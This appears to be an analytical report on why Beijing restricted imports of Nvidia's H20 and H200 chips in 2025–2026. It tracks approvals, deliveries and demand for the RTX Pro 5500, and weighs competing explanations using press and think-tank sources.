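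Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 grew after Lutnick and Bessent publicly described it as a fourth-generation chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth. China's Commerce Ministry denied that it had ever asked Washington to lift the ban. Even an official who took no offence could have concluded that buying the H20 would serve American aims.

Rhodium Group argued in July 2025 that the Trump administration's approach had come too late. The Biden administration had tried to hold China below a fixed level of computing performance. The Trump administration seemed to prefer a sliding scale, letting Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improved, so that Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia's CUDA software and Huawei would lose customers. Rhodium thought this might have worked before the October 2022 controls, but that after three years of restrictions, Beijing would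 not let its economy depend on its main rival, and Chinese companies would keep investing in Huawei's technology in case Washington cut them off again.

Rhodium correctly warned that the American plan depended on Beijing not interfering, but it was too optimistic about Nvidia's immediate sales. It expected the company to have "no trouble finding buyers" in the near term because of CUDA's advantages. Buyers did exist, but Beijing interfered almost at once.

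### Was Beijing protecting Huawei and Cambricon?

The H20 was unusually easy for Beijing to give up because its main use was inference, where Huawei's and Cambricon's chips had made the most progress. RANE judged that Huawei's best Ascend chips beat the H20 in computing power, though not in memory or software. It argued that China was acting against Nvidia because it had become more confident in its own suppliers after years of subsidies, including a $47.5 billion chip fund launched in 2024.

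Every H20 a Chinese company bought was a sale Huawei or Cambricon might have made. In a September 2025 Bloomberg column carried by the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke described how a shift to domestic chips could reinforce itself. As more developers build on these chips, their makers can afford more research and production, which makes the chips more attractive to other developers.

China still had too few domestic chips to replace the H20. Thorbecke cites an estimate of about 143,000 chips from Cambricon in 2025. Even with the higher estimate of 700,000 from Huawei, the combined total would have been below the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024. The Financial Times reported that some policymakers wanted to ban all foreign chips for inference, but that short supply made an immediate ban unlikely.

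Beijing may have decided it could tolerate the shortage for a while. Chinese companies had stockpiled H20s before April, and China reportedly aimed to triple its output of AI chips in 2026. Dan Kim, a former US Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, thought China was signalling that it would accept less dependence on American chips "even if it comes at a cost to advanced AI systems".

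Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the full range of measures better than the other motives do. The subsidies and the data-centre rule both create demand for Chinese chips, regardless of what Nvidia does about security or how American officials talk. A government with this aim might let a few companies buy a better American chip for work that domestic chips handle badly, such as training the largest models, and keep it out of the rest of the market. According to a report by The Information that Thorbecke cites, DeepSeek was already training some models on Huawei chips and its largest on Nvidia's.

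### Or was it holding out for a better chip?

Kim also called the restrictions "a signaling tool" in the ongoing trade talks, with each side bringing as much as possible into the negotiations. Thorbecke thought it "very plausible" that China was trying to get better technology from Washington. Some Chinese buyers were waiting to see whether the United States would approve a weakened Blackwell chip.

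Beijing had good reason to think pressure on Washington worked. Its restrictions on rare earths had led Washington to negotiate. The day before Nvidia announced the H20's return, SAMR had conditionally approved a merger between two American software companies, Synopsys and Ansys, and Rhodium suspected that China had traded this approval for looser American controls on chip-design software.

Chris Miller of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, would not say whether Beijing was bargaining or really trying to block foreign chips, and said that "perhaps Xi's not sure either". Beijing did not have to choose between the two while the H20 was the only chip on offer. Turning it down helped Huawei and might also bring a better offer, because under a sliding-scale export policy every improvement in Huawei's chips would give Washington a reason to let Nvidia sell a stronger one.

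Bargaining for better chips and protecting Huawei would conflict only once Washington offered a stronger chip. Beijing would then let its companies buy the chip freely if it had been bargaining for one, or limit or refuse purchases if it was protecting Huawei. Thorbecke called Beijing's response to such an offer the biggest test of whether it was "truly over Nvidia". In December 2025, Washington agreed to allow sales of the H200.

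## How did Beijing respond when Washington allowed the H200?

Beijing let in only a small number of H200s. By early November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Washington was no longer the main obstacle, since it had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip.

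### What Washington offered

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. He said Xi Jinping had "responded positively". *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that the White House planned to collect the money as an import tax. The chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, then go on to China. The offer did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or the upcoming Rubin generation.

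The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen anyone who used them remotely. Trump had imposed the 25 percent duty by proclamation on 14 January, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

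### Why was the H200 harder to refuse than the H20?

The H20 was useful mainly for inference, where Huawei could compete, but the H200 can also train large models.

The H200 scores 15,832 on total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, according to a Bernstein Research report cited by the South China Morning Post. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the H200's score is more than six times the H20's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C. That would give the 910C a score of about 12,000.

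IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that this gap was wider in practice. Huawei's software was prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, and IFP expected China's total output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of America's. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the AI computing power that China could add in 2026. McGuire and IFP both criticised the sale, so they had a reason to stress how much it would help China, but Chinese companies seem to have agreed that the chip was valuable. Reuters reported in December that the companies had ordered more than two million.

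### What did Beijing do in December?

Chinese regulators first discussed how to allow limited access to the H200. Sources told the Financial Times that buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why domestic suppliers could not meet their needs. Trivium China, a research firm, relayed that report in *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) and said Beijing was unlikely to let in H200s on a large scale. Three days later, the firm described officials as "struggling mightily" over whether to allow the chip and on what conditions.

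That week the Financial Times also reported that China had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to the "xinchuang" list, a catalogue of domestic technology that influences what the public sector buys. According to Semafor's *China encourages AI companies to buy domestic chips* (2025), the list had reportedly circulated before Trump's announcement. Despite the timing, it therefore seems less like an answer to him than a measure in line with the order a month earlier that new state-funded data centres use domestic chips. Neither the list nor the order bound private companies.

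Beijing said very little in public, then or later. In July 2026 a spokesperson for its Washington embassy said that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation" of technology, a statement compatible with almost any import policy. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese approvals therefore comes from anonymous sources.

### January's instructions and approvals

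Beijing's private instructions changed several times in January 2026. In the first week, officials reportedly told some companies to pause H200 purchases so that they could not stockpile the chip before Beijing settled its conditions. One condition under discussion would require every H200 buyer to also buy a set proportion of domestic chips. Customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

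Beijing next told buyers to purchase the H200 only when "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research labs as an example of an acceptable buyer, but officials did not define the term. According to The Decoder, they were probably vague on purpose so that they could relax the rule if Chinese AI models fell behind. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing would bar the chip from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, regardless of what it allowed private companies to do.

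By 23 January officials had told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that they could prepare orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). Five days later, four sources told Reuters that Beijing had approved the three companies' purchase of more than 400,000 H200s. Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips* reports that DeepSeek also received permission.

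These approvals did not lead to immediate purchases. Beijing was still deciding what conditions to attach, and a source in the Reuters story carried by The Standard, *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*, said the terms were too restrictive for companies to place orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed that none of these companies had yet ordered any H200s. The two million "orders" Reuters had reported in December were therefore probably requests rather than firm commitments to buy.

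American conditions also caused some of the delay. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that in early February Nvidia was still refusing to accept a US requirement for checks on its customers. By May, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia still had no revenue from the H200 in China. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said she was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

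### How many chips arrived?

In July Beijing relaxed its position, but only for a limited number of chips. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s for training if they explained how many they needed and why. For inference, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. The total might be fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg summary of The Information's report. That is less than half the number Beijing had reportedly approved for three companies in January. For comparison, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to the article.

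This report is more reliable than most because the South China Morning Post confirmed the plan with its own source. The newspaper's account, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), quotes Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer who thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's shortage of computing power in the near term. Competition with American labs may also have influenced the decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* attributes the easing to concern about delaying Chinese AI developers, who were trying to match models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

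A week after the July report, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first sizeable deliveries to the mainland came soon afterwards. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in the preceding weeks. Each purchase needed approval from the NDRC, China's planning agency.

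In November, Reuters reported that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong (carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but nobody gave a figure.

| Stage | Date | Number of H200s |
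|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' requests | December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Chinese approval for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | January 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Chinese plan for limited purchases | July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
| US licences, for about ten companies | Reported by August 2026 | Up to 100,000 per company |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 | About 20,000 |
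| Delivered to "several" companies | By early November 2026 | About 10,000 each |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | Early November 2026 | About 600,000 |

Even if all ten licensed companies had each received 10,000 chips, the total would have been only 100,000. That is a twentieth of what Chinese companies had requested, and a tenth of what Washington would have allowed if every licence had the same limit.

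The H200 still did not have large-scale approval by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from data-centre processors in China, according to a summary of the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Even without those sales, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported.

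### Which government wanted the chips kept outside the mainland?

The Chinese government wanted companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises an August Financial Times report. Regulators told companies that they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, and use them there.

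The US rule of January 2026 does not require Chinese companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland. It offers case-by-case review for buyers located in China and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries. The American licences also covered use in Hong Kong. The summary of *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) states that most of each company's "U.S.-licensed allowance" must stay outside the mainland, which a reader could take for an American condition.

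Hong Kong was not a practical substitute for the mainland because it lacked suitable data centres and enough electricity. Sources in 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong newspaper's account of the same report, hoped Beijing would gradually relax the limits. Nvidia was then holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers. That stock probably overlaps with the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong in November, so adding the two figures would count some chips twice.

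Chinese companies evidently still wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips, about three times the price a year earlier.

### Why did Beijing treat the RTX Pro 5500 differently?

MIIT, the industry ministry, reportedly signalled in September 2026 that it would approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US export limits. HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) describes the card as a workstation model with 84 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $11,400. A year earlier, the CAC had reportedly told companies to stop ordering a similar product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

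ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent quickly placed orders, which by 20 October exceeded 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of them, according to a Reuters estimate cited in Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Two weeks later, reported orders had doubled to $70 billion and Nvidia could fill only about 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the orders at 6 million cards and forecasts that tens of thousands will arrive by early 2027.

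Nvidia's production was therefore the main limit on the supply of the RTX Pro 5500, whereas Beijing was blocking hundreds of thousands of H200s that had already been made. The RTX orders may overstate what companies need, since buyers who expect to receive a small fraction of an order have a reason to ask for more. They still suggest that Chinese suppliers were not meeting demand.

Beijing's tolerance of the card is somewhat puzzling, because a card this weak is probably more useful for inference than for training the largest models, and Beijing wanted to reserve inference for Chinese chips. The most likely explanation is that Chinese chipmakers could not supply enough chips for inference either, and that officials thought a weak card would harm Huawei less than the H200 would. Nvidia's limited production also reduced the risk to domestic suppliers, although Beijing may not have known in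 September how limited it would be.

### Does China still need Nvidia?

Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, called the January approvals a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because its leading AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep up. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* also cites Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said imports of advanced chips could relieve pressure on AI research. Wei's remark is notable because Chinese chipmakers have the most to gain from keeping Nvidia out.

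The Decoder concluded in January that Beijing had chosen to prioritize its chip industry over AI developers' access to American processors. James argued in August that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market.

Chang was right about what companies needed, but the approvals she cited brought them few chips. The Decoder described Beijing's actions more accurately. James's claim is harder to accept, since the price of H200 servers tripled and companies ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards. Domestic chips may have had most of the legal market by August, but that was partly because Beijing kept out their strongest competitor.

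The analysts in Feng's article saw the July plan as a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage of training chips while Chinese companies developed better ones. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations had made a similar point in December, when she said that Beijing "buys today to learn today" and intends to do without American chips eventually.

### Which explanations for refusing the H20 fit the H200?

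Of the four explanations for the H20 refusal, protecting domestic chipmakers fits best, because the July plan let in a few strong chips for training and favoured Chinese chips for inference. The idea of making companies buy domestic chips with each H200 also fits this explanation. The RTX Pro 5500 is the main exception, and suggests that Beijing would compromise when the shortage became severe enough.

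Security fears could explain why Beijing reportedly barred state bodies from buying the H200, but they explain the Hong Kong arrangement less well. If Nvidia could shut down or spy on a chip remotely, ByteDance would face much the same danger in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen.

Trump presented the H200 sales in friendly terms, as an agreement with Xi, but Beijing still kept most of the chips out. Offence at American officials' remarks therefore explains very little of Beijing's response.

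It is harder to rule out that Beijing was bargaining for a better chip. Michael Horowitz, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in December that China might reject the H200 and then demand Blackwell. But if Beijing had mainly wanted chips of the H200's quality, it could have let its companies buy them. In addition, the conditions officials reportedly discussed were demands on Chinese buyers, such as justifying each purchase or buying Huawei chips as well, which Washington could not have met by offering a better chip.
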